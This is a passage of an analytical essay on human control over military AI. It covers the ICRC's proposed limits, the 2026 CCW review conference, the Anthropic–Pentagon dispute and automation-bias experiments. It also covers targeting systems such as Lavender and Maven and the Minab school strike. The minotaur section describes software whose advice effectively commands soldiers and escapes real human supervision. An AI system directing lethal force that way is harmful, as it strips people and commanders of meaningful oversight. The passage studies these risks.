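The city case needs a clearer rule. Read literally, the limit on situations could restrict the very defences that protect the most civilians.

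Otherwise, the proposal would not change most current practice. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and forces use most of these weapons where there are no civilians. Landmines, which are simple autonomous weapons, are the main exception. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) wrote that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

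Supporters of delegation rely mainly on missile defence, much of which the ICRC would allow. The remaining dispute is about attacks on people on foot or on objects with civilian uses, swarms whose behaviour nobody can predict, and long unsupervised searches over wide areas. The ICRC's limits would, for instance, have barred a weapon that chose its own targets from attacking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

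The proposal does not cover decision-support systems. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour suggested by a computer is not using an autonomous weapon, so neither ban applies. People who want humans to make these decisions need another standard for judging whether that officer is really deciding.

### Meaningful human control

Supporters of this position usually cite the standard of "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 and which has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews to list four common elements: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene with enough time to understand what is happening, a weapon found in testing to be predictable and reliable, and a system of accountability from design to retirement. The UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control",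 which is no more precise.

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and two colleagues, all at the Dutch research organisation TNO, try to make the idea usable by engineers. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. In their account, people must make all the moral decisions in a team, but machines may carry out decisions that people have already made.

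A guided torpedo passes this test because the crew chose its target before launch. The case is less clear for an intelligent mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, since nobody chose the particular ship. An uncrewed boat with orders to neutralise any vessel it classifies as a threat is even more doubtful, because the software determines what counts as a threat. The researchers accept that the boundary is not sharp and that experts must judge each case.

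The researchers also separate control by time. With prior control, people decide before the moral problem arises, as when a captain sets standing rules for automatic missile defence. This gives them time to think, but they know less about the situation. With real-time control, such as switching the defence off for an approaching aircraft, people know more but may have to hurry. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes.

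This account suits high-tempo defence because it doesn't require a separate approval for each missile. Its weakness is that it depends on how precisely people can describe a target in advance. "Enemy tank" is too imprecise a description when the battlefield contains captured tanks, abandoned tanks and tanks whose crews are climbing out to surrender.

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia propose replacing the standard with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and becomes impossible when an enemy jams the link. They borrow from mission command, the practice in which a leader sets out the purpose, limits and acceptable risks of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. The machine would then act within the commander's intent, which is the machine-led mode under human direction. An earlier version by Devitt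 drew on advance care directives, in which patients record their wishes in case they can't express them later.

The proposal's main difficulty is its comparison of machines with human subordinates. A lieutenant can see when an order no longer serves its purpose and can refuse one that is unlawful. In their own table of command principles, which relies on earlier work, the researchers rate mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. Commanders could compensate by writing very precise orders, but that would amount to prior control in the Dutch sense. If they gave a machine a loose order such as "hold the valley", it would have to decide whom to attack, which the Dutch account forbids.

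### The review conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted treaty negotiations to start at once. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, they called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee suggested 30 days over 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

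The convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. An expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries support binding measures, and the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them.

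Supporters of a treaty disagree about how much they gained. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. Thöni also treated the mandate as the start of work on an international instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

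The outcome leaves the governments that resisted with the option of voluntary guidelines and a veto over anything stronger. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that they mainly objected to a legally binding result. Activists quoted by the Associated Press accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

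The content of the instrument matters as much as its legal form. The expert group's draft of July 2026 would prohibit using these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires, and it calls for human judgement and control. The ICRC welcomed the draft as a basis for negotiation but complained that it did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature. A binding treaty without those two provisions would still fall well short of what the ICRC wants.

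### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, a contract dispute raised the related question of who may set limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said such weapons needed safeguards that did not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

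The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also insisted that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company later sued.

Both sides said in February that they did not want such weapons in use at the time. They disagreed about whether a supplier could write that limit into a contract. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But a manufacturer may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and it can reasonably refuse a use it considers unsafe.

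Neither side took the ICRC's position. Amodei's objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough and the safeguards existed. The Pentagon's assurance described its intentions at the time, and its April targeting doctrine anticipated that future wars might require complete autonomy.

### Three replies to the position

Supporters of delegation reply that people also make poor decisions in heavy fighting. But a machine that made fewer mistakes than people in realistic tests could still make more in some battles. Suppose that in tests, soldiers wrongly fire on 5% of surrendering enemies and a program on 2%. The soldiers' mistakes would vary with the person and the moment, but the program's 2% might include everyone who surrenders while lying down, and every copy would repeat that mistake until someone corrected it. In a battle where half of those surrendering were lying down,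 the program's error rate would be at least 50%.

If realistic trials showed that machines spared more people, the legal argument would be much weaker, and the case would then rest on responsibility and dignity.

Another reply, which Britain accepted until recently, is that existing law is enough. The ICRC agrees that existing law already constrains autonomous weapons and prohibits some of them, but argues that it does "not hold all the answers". For example, lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. If it begins at activation, the commander must assess every possible strike beforehand. If it begins only when the sensors match something to a target profile, no human is deciding to attack at that moment. Because of this disagreement, two armies could both follow the law carefully and still field very different weapons.

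A stronger objection is that new rules might not survive the approach of a major war. The ICRC cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. The ICRC also cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to in 1995, before armies had used the weapons widely. That ban has held up better, but armies had much less to gain from blinding lasers than many officers now expect to gain from autonomous weapons.

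The remaining objection is that human approval at machine speed may be meaningless. Van Diggelen and colleagues largely agree, since they consider control meaningful only if people have enough time and understand the situation. They warn that leaving someone with an impossible decision only makes that person a scapegoat for the system designers' mistakes. Supporters of human decisions should therefore reject rushed approvals too. People can decide in advance which missiles a machine may shoot down, but they would have to slow down or abandon an attack on people that was too fast for them to judge.

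Requiring a human decision on force would slow attacks, so a military would miss opportunities and sometimes lose more of its own soldiers. The law of war already requires militaries to accept similar losses. Soldiers may not kill their prisoners, for instance, even when guarding them puts the unit in danger. It is less certain that governments would accept slower attacks in a war for national survival.

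## Two objections to the expected shift towards machine control

Supporters of delegation expect a large war to push armies towards machine control, and many people who want humans to make decisions on force fear that it will. Both groups tend to assume that the machines will work in such a war and that people will direct them. Jon Lindsay, an American political scientist, doubts that the machines will work, and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke doubt that people will stay in charge.

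### Why war removes the conditions for automation

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) starts from an economic model that divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of an object in a photograph. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. A program can forecast the chance of rain, but whether someone should carry an umbrella depends on how much they mind getting wet.

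Lindsay argues that current AI automates prediction. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both depend on institutions. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because it has standard maps, records of earlier trips and managers who agree on what the business is for. Laws, contracts and technical standards keep these conditions fairly stable.

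War between states undermines both data and judgement. The data are poor because wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy hides and lies. Lindsay draws on the theory of why wars start to argue that two governments that agreed on who would win and at what cost would usually settle rather than fight. The outbreak of war is therefore evidence that at least one of them has misjudged the situation, and software trained on the past will probably also fail to predict events that surprise governments. Judgement suffers because ministers, generals, allies and voters disagree about the aims of the war, which targets are acceptable and when to stop.

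Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in routine tasks that resemble civilian work and have standard procedures, such as supply, administration, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He also sees potential for it in the "grey zone" of subversion and sabotage short of open war, and in surveillance and censorship by authoritarian governments at home. He considers major combat the least promising setting, which is nearly the reverse of the expectation that machine control increases with intensity. Armies that adopt AI would also need more skilled people, because someone has to find new data, repair the software and decide what it should predict as the war changes.

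His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel and published his objections in 1985. He argued that programmers could not know what enemy warheads and decoys would look like, and that the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the whole system realistically before it had to work. Ordinary military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers had flown to navy ships by helicopter to make them, but a nuclear missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs.

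### Deception, novelty and what machines can count

Johnson (2022) makes a related argument about how commanders understand a situation in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*. The American strategist John Boyd described a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), which officers often cite as a reason to act faster than the enemy. Johnson thinks they neglect orientation, in which people interpret what they see using experience, culture and new information. Suppose a column of trucks drives away from the front. Software trained on earlier retreats may report a retreat, while an officer who knows the opposing general's habits may suspect a trick.

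According to Johnson, machine predictions get worse when data are sparse, biased or manipulated by an enemy. Nuclear war is the extreme case of sparse data. He goes further than Lindsay by seeing problems with automating even routine operations during complex, fast-moving combat, and by arguing that confining AI to tactics would do little to limit its effects on strategy, because small actions can have large political consequences.

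But novelty and deception also cause people to make mistakes, and Johnson accepts that human decisions in these conditions are far from perfect. In the calculation given earlier, an unfamiliar situation raises both the human error rate *p* and the machine error rate *m*, so his argument holds only if *m* rises more. That is plausible when the enemy does something absent from the training data, but Johnson supports it with military theory and the study of complex systems, not with measured error rates.

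Peter Layton worries that machines may change how an army prefers to fight. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), he contrasts two styles. Manoeuvre aims to surprise enemy commanders so badly that their forces stop resisting. Positional warfare places troops where the enemy must attack at a disadvantage, then destroys the attackers faster than the enemy can replace them. Software can count destroyed vehicles but can't measure panic well, so Layton expects teams of people and machines to drift towards positional fighting.

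Suppose a planning program compares two options. Holding a ridge should destroy 40 enemy vehicles for 10 lost. A night advance should destroy 15 for 12 lost, but it also has a 30% chance of panicking the enemy brigade into abandoning another 150. That adds 45 on average, so the advance removes 60 vehicles for 12 lost and is the better plan. The 30% is a guess about the morale of several thousand enemy soldiers. If the planners leave it out because they have no data for it, the program will recommend holding the ridge.

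Layton's evidence from combat is weak, as he partly admits. He suggests that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, may have contributed to the shift towards positional war in 2023, though he calls this "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields, trenches, artillery and small drones explain much of that shift on their own. He also suggests that Israel's targeting software encouraged attrition in Gaza.

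Machines can also produce surprises. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, made this point in *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, a recorded debate with Sparrow (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023). He noted that programs have found opening moves in chess and Go whose value human players did not fully understand until later in the game. Those programs were built to win, and the rules defined winning exactly. A military program scored on how many vehicles it destroys will favour attrition because its designers chose that measure. Layton's warning therefore applies mainly to how people set the goal, and he agrees that designers can choose how much weight the machine's advice receives.

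### Missile defence as a test

The success of automatic guns on warships needs explaining if intense war suits machines least. Lindsay assesses war against eight conditions for machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He finds most of them very hard to meet, though tolerance for error is somewhat easier. The table applies the same conditions to two jobs that could arise in the same war. The ratings are illustrative and assume that the ship faces low, fast missiles over open sea.

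| Condition that favours automation | Defending a ship | Directing a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | Yes: radar tracks in, shots out | No: relevant facts and options keep changing |
| Many past examples | Some, mostly from test ranges and exercises | Few comparable wars |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes: the interceptor hits or misses | No: leaders dispute the goals, and results may take months |
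| No long reasoning from general knowledge | Yes, unless an aircraft might be civilian | No |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Mostly, though investigators may want one later | No: superiors and courts expect reasons |
| Tolerance for error | High for a wasted interceptor, very low for an airliner | Varies, and very low for nuclear operations |
| Slow change | Partly: physics is stable, but decoys and flight paths change | No |
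| No need for physical skill | Yes while firing, but people reload and repair | Yes for planning, no for carrying out the plan |

Ship defence meets most of the conditions, while a campaign meets very few. Lindsay would probably agree, since he advises readers to divide "military AI" into small tasks and grants that machines may do well in tactical combat that resembles a game with a clear score. His objection is strong against a machine-led campaign but much weaker against machine-led defence of a ship during one.

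The Strategic Defense Initiative was also a form of missile defence, so the type of task cannot be the whole explanation. Whether people can practise the task and correct mistakes matters more. A ship's crew can fire at target drones, study each interception and install better software before the next patrol. The system Parnas criticised would have had its first realistic test in an actual war. A ship's crew would face part of the same problem against a salvo of new missiles with unfamiliar decoys.

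The length of a war matters for the same reason. An army that meets one type of drone every night for six months collects thousands of examples of it, which is why Ukrainian battlefield data are valuable to Britain. If the enemy then changes the drone's shape or route, some of those examples become useless. Machines may therefore perform worst in the first days of a war and just after each enemy innovation. Commanders also feel the most pressure to delegate to machines at those times, because the attacks are new and their people are overloaded.

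Better AI has weakened part of Lindsay's case. In 2023 he treated extended reasoning and general knowledge as serious obstacles, and language models have since improved greatly at both. But a better model cannot make an enemy predictable or settle a dispute between allies over war aims.

Another of Lindsay's arguments would hold even if the machines worked perfectly. Fighting partly reveals how much each side is willing to suffer, and a government that loses only robots reveals very little. Its opponent may then attack civilians, widen the war or prolong it to find out how much that government will endure. Lindsay sees some evidence of this in responses to American drone campaigns. The argument applies best to a rich state fighting a weak opponent from a distance. When two capable states fight on land, both are likely to lose many people as well as machines, so the fighting still reveals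 how much each is willing to suffer.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre compares people directing machines to a centaur, half human and half horse. The person contributes flexibility and moral judgement, and the machine contributes speed, sensors and precision. Scharre borrowed the image from "centaur chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. One of his examples is the American C-RAM, a radar-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar bombs. It can engage targets without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

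Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, replace the centaur with the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, to represent a team of people directed by AI. Their main reason is that engineers have found much of military thinking easier to automate than soldiers' physical work. Computers can combine reports from satellites, drones and cameras and rank hundreds of targets, but robots still struggle to cross rubble, carry ammunition up a staircase or repair an engine in the mud.

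Software already directs people's physical work in Amazon's warehouses. It assigns goods to storage places that will shorten later collection, so workers could not find an item without its instructions. It also decides what to fetch, while people walk, lift and pack. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an artillery battery working in a similar way, with soldiers towing and loading the guns while a computer chooses the targets and aims.

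Soldiers can come under pressure to obey a machine without being ordered to. Infantry may wear headsets that mark threats and suggest routes. If the advice is usually right and draws on information from drones and sensors that the soldiers don't have, ignoring it endangers the whole squad. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, adds to the pressure. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to acquire the force of orders.

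This would have different results on land, at sea and in the air. An aircraft has to sense, steer and avoid obstacles but rarely has to handle objects, so software can replace the crew altogether. On land, many people would still be needed to dig, climb, load and clear buildings, and software would be more likely to direct them than replace them. Warships fall in between. Computers may plan routes, run air defence and rank targets, but sailors still have to service engines and load weapons. In the debate, Sparrow pictured a submarine on which one or two mechanics grease the engines and reload torpedoes while the computer decides what to attack. He also thought that war in space would be entirely robotic and that armies would need human infantry for a long time.

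The war in Ukraine partly contradicts this picture. The armed ground robots used there are mechanical bodies that people control remotely. Tracks and wheels work well enough for some jobs, such as carrying supplies or holding a trench with a machine gun. The claim that bodies are harder to automate is more convincing for climbing stairs, making repairs and loading than for land warfare as a whole.

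The claim about thinking also needs limits. Ranking targets is mostly prediction in Lindsay's sense, which AI is good at, but commanding an army also requires judgement. Sparrow and Henschke regard an AI general as a distant possibility that depends on much more accurate simulations of war. Their view is compatible with that of Lindsay, who denies that such a general would have the data or the agreed aims it needs.

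They also concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, because the label depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A squad that follows software is a minotaur, but if a human officer assigns its mission, the larger unit looks like a centaur. Some PLA writers expect commanders to share decisions with a "command brain", which also leaves it unclear who leads.

A single weapon can also fit both descriptions. Scharre presents the C-RAM as a centaur because a person authorises the shot. Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is really a minotaur because its operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. They give no figures on how often operators refuse a recommended shot, or how often they are right to do so, which would be needed to settle the question.

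They see moral arguments on both sides. Software that finds threats sooner could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives, and commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless risk. But letting a machine send soldiers to die may treat them merely as tools. Human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, so it is hard to limit this worry to machines. Anyone who still thinks it is wrong for a machine to command soldiers will find it difficult to explain why a machine should be allowed to kill people.

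### Scharre's reply

Scharre accepted much of the criticism in the debate. He called the paper compelling and agreed that the minotaur was a good warning. He also conceded that centaur chess was over, because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner only gets in the way. The former world champion Garry Kasparov now describes the person as a shepherd who chooses the right program for each job.

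Scharre answers that people still choose how to adopt a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently because their rules and societies differ. An army could likewise decide that some tasks belong to people even if machines perform them better. He considers decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession, and he has found officers to be among the most conservative people on this question.

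He also expected adoption to be slow. In 2023 he estimated that AI received about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, although a former defence secretary had called it his top priority. Officers resist changes that threaten their identity, as sailors did when steam replaced sails. Commanders might welcome a machine that reacts quickly but distrust one that recommends a strange move and can't explain it.

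The objection about slow adoption now looks weak. By late 2026 the Pentagon was planning a separate command for autonomous warfare, and AI-assisted software had helped it plan strikes on Iran very quickly. The objection about choice still holds, though Sparrow reasonably replied that fear of an opponent who delegates first would limit that choice. The choice may also become hard to reverse, because generals who no longer make these decisions in real wars may lose the skill.

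Sparrow also noticed that confidence in machines has limits in practice. He used to ask defence specialists who predicted that AI would outperform people whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few were willing to. He himself would firmly oppose letting a machine's advice determine when to start a war.

### What officers and cadets trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has surveyed American officers and cadets about these arrangements. His work with Sparrow separates tactical decisions from strategic ones, because a soldier might trust software to pick out a tank but not to plan a war.

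Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the results in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, where Lushenko says that senior officers support AI capabilities they do not trust. He attributes this to military leaders' belief that AI will transform war and that the United States must use it to stay ahead. By contrast, he and Sparrow found that training can lead cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions.

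Lushenko described both findings in general terms, so they indicate the direction of any effect but not its size. They still cast doubt on Scharre's hope that professional caution will keep people in charge. Officers who distrust a system but support it anyway will do little to restrain its use, and the finding about cadets suggests that later generations may be less cautious.

Lushenko's survey experiment, open to all US Army chaplains, shows how such attitudes can vary with the setting. The survey described drone strikes under loose or strict targeting standards, in either a declared war zone, such as Iraq or Afghanistan, or an undeclared one, such as Pakistan. The chaplains' judgments of a strike's legality and morality could differ widely, especially depending on the type of war zone. Some also considered a strike legitimate without supporting it as strongly. Because the experiment concerned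 drones, not AI, it offers only indirect evidence about machine control.

None of these surveys measures whether humans or machines are actually in control. An officer may express distrust on a questionnaire and still accept every recommendation during a night of air raids. Henschke adds that whether people trust a system is separate from whether it deserves their trust. Software does not become more accurate when cadets learn to trust it.

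### Where the predictions differ

If machine control simply rises with intensity, an army should delegate more to machines in a major war than in peacetime, across most of its work. If Lindsay is right, the pattern will be less even. A quiet supply depot may be more automated than a headquarters directing a large offensive, and combat units should take tasks back from machines whenever the enemy does something new. Records of when crews switch off automatic modes could test this. If Layton is right, two armies with similar planning software will settle into static fighting even where the ground and their forces would allow them to manoeuvre.

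If the minotaur argument is right, some changes in control would not appear on an organisation chart. As fighting intensifies, officers might still approve each attack and soldiers might still pull each trigger, but they would reject fewer of the software's recommendations and become less able to work when it fails. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the ICRC's proposed treaty appears to cover software that only advises, so neither would address this change. The size of the human force would also vary more by domain than by intensity, with few people in the air and many on the ground.

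Both objections could be right, which would be worse than if only one were. People defer to software because it has usually been right, because they are busy and because it uses more information than they have. These reasons still apply when the enemy tries something new. People who had come to trust a planning program during months of routine work would still trust it when its data no longer matched the war.

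## Whether people can supervise machines at high tempo

Hybrid control works only if the person who approves or vetoes an attack can notice the machine's mistake before the weapon fires. Automation bias makes this less likely because it leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should trust. Two cases from air defence show how crews can fail in opposite ways.

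### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

When the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers had the right data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes to identify it. Sailors told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's records showed it climbing. The US Navy's investigation concluded that the Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role in the incident.

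Aegis supplied the civilian airliner's altitude and transponder code, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore slightly overstate the machine's role when they write, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen, after the software had classified both aircraft as missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid. Units also habitually relied on the automatic settings.

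Britain's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed and that the software's criteria for recognising a radar-hunting missile were too broad. The battery's main communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little contact with other units. They had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. A Pentagon advisory board later recommended more operator involvement.

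Even very accurate software would sometimes have misled these crews, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A ship-hunting weapon makes more mistakes in busy waters for the same reason. If the enemy fired ten missiles, and the software detected them all but also mistook one in 10,000 of 40,000 coalition flights for a missile, four of the 14 missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft.

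In both the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, people who expected an attack accepted an early label and didn't test it against information that could have refuted it. Considered separately, the cases suggest opposite lessons about whether crews should trust their instruments more (*Vincennes*) or less (Patriot). More time doesn't guarantee that a crew will test a label, since the *Vincennes* crew had several minutes. A supervisor also needs a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first.

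### Experiments on automated advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, used such advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

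Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed an estimated 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, the differences are modest, and few participants were at the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both questions on AI correctly.

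Changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than a coin toss, so many had good reason to accept advice from a system they believed was well tested.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

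| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Received correct AI advice but did not switch, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was ready for use. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing.

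The researchers interpret the last row of the table as evidence that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but they report 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, about 524 (five rounds for each of 236 cadets, with advice in four of the nine conditions). The count therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, which would exaggerate aversion.

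The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The public survey took place three years earlier, before chatbots became common, and covered nine countries. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

*Black Box Warfare* studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike threatened heavy civilian harm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from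 software, but more detailed information closed the gap.

This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically obey computers. It is weaker evidence that they can catch a computer's mistakes, because someone may distrust software in general and still approve the wrong target. Detail that makes people more willing to approve good targets might also make them more willing to approve bad ones.

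In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to military cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) showed 81 cadets 12 short films each. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some films carried correct labels of the kind that recognition software produces, some had false labels and some had none. The cadets seemed to trust their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect. The result also may not apply to an officer approving a strike on a distant building, who often can't see the target directly.

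None of these experiments reproduces a long shift spent approving targets from a system that is nearly always right. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. The difference matters because, according to an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality.

### Lavender and Gospel

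The best-known claims about supervision in combat come from Gaza. In 2023 and 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Gospel that suggested buildings to attack and another called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 people. Officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

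Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues, citing the *Washington Post*, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

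The dispute affects which remedy might work. If officers had time to check but deferred to the software, better training might help. If commanders accepted a 10% error rate as policy, the officers were following orders, and training them to be more sceptical would change little. No outside body has verified that rate, but applied to 37,000 names it would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. Checking that a target was male would miss most of these errors, because any man the software had wrongly marked would pass.

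The official denials also do not settle how carefully people reviewed each target. A commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds.

### Maven and the war with Iran

American forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, in the 2026 war with Iran. It combines satellite pictures, surveillance and other intelligence on a shared map, where staff can also plan strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven before 2026 needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

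Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. The American count of targets struck passed 1,000 on the first day and reached 11,000 within weeks, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI helped staff process information quickly but humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

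Cooper's statement does not include what information people saw or how often they rejected a recommendation, so it is hard to tell whether they were supervising the system or mainly passing along its results.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The death toll is disputed.

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children among them |
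|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, in early April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| US officials, in March | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, the prosecutor's, which lists 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers, as well as parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries Bloomberg's figures. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives the estimate of at least 175, and Egypt Independent reports the Iranian estimate.

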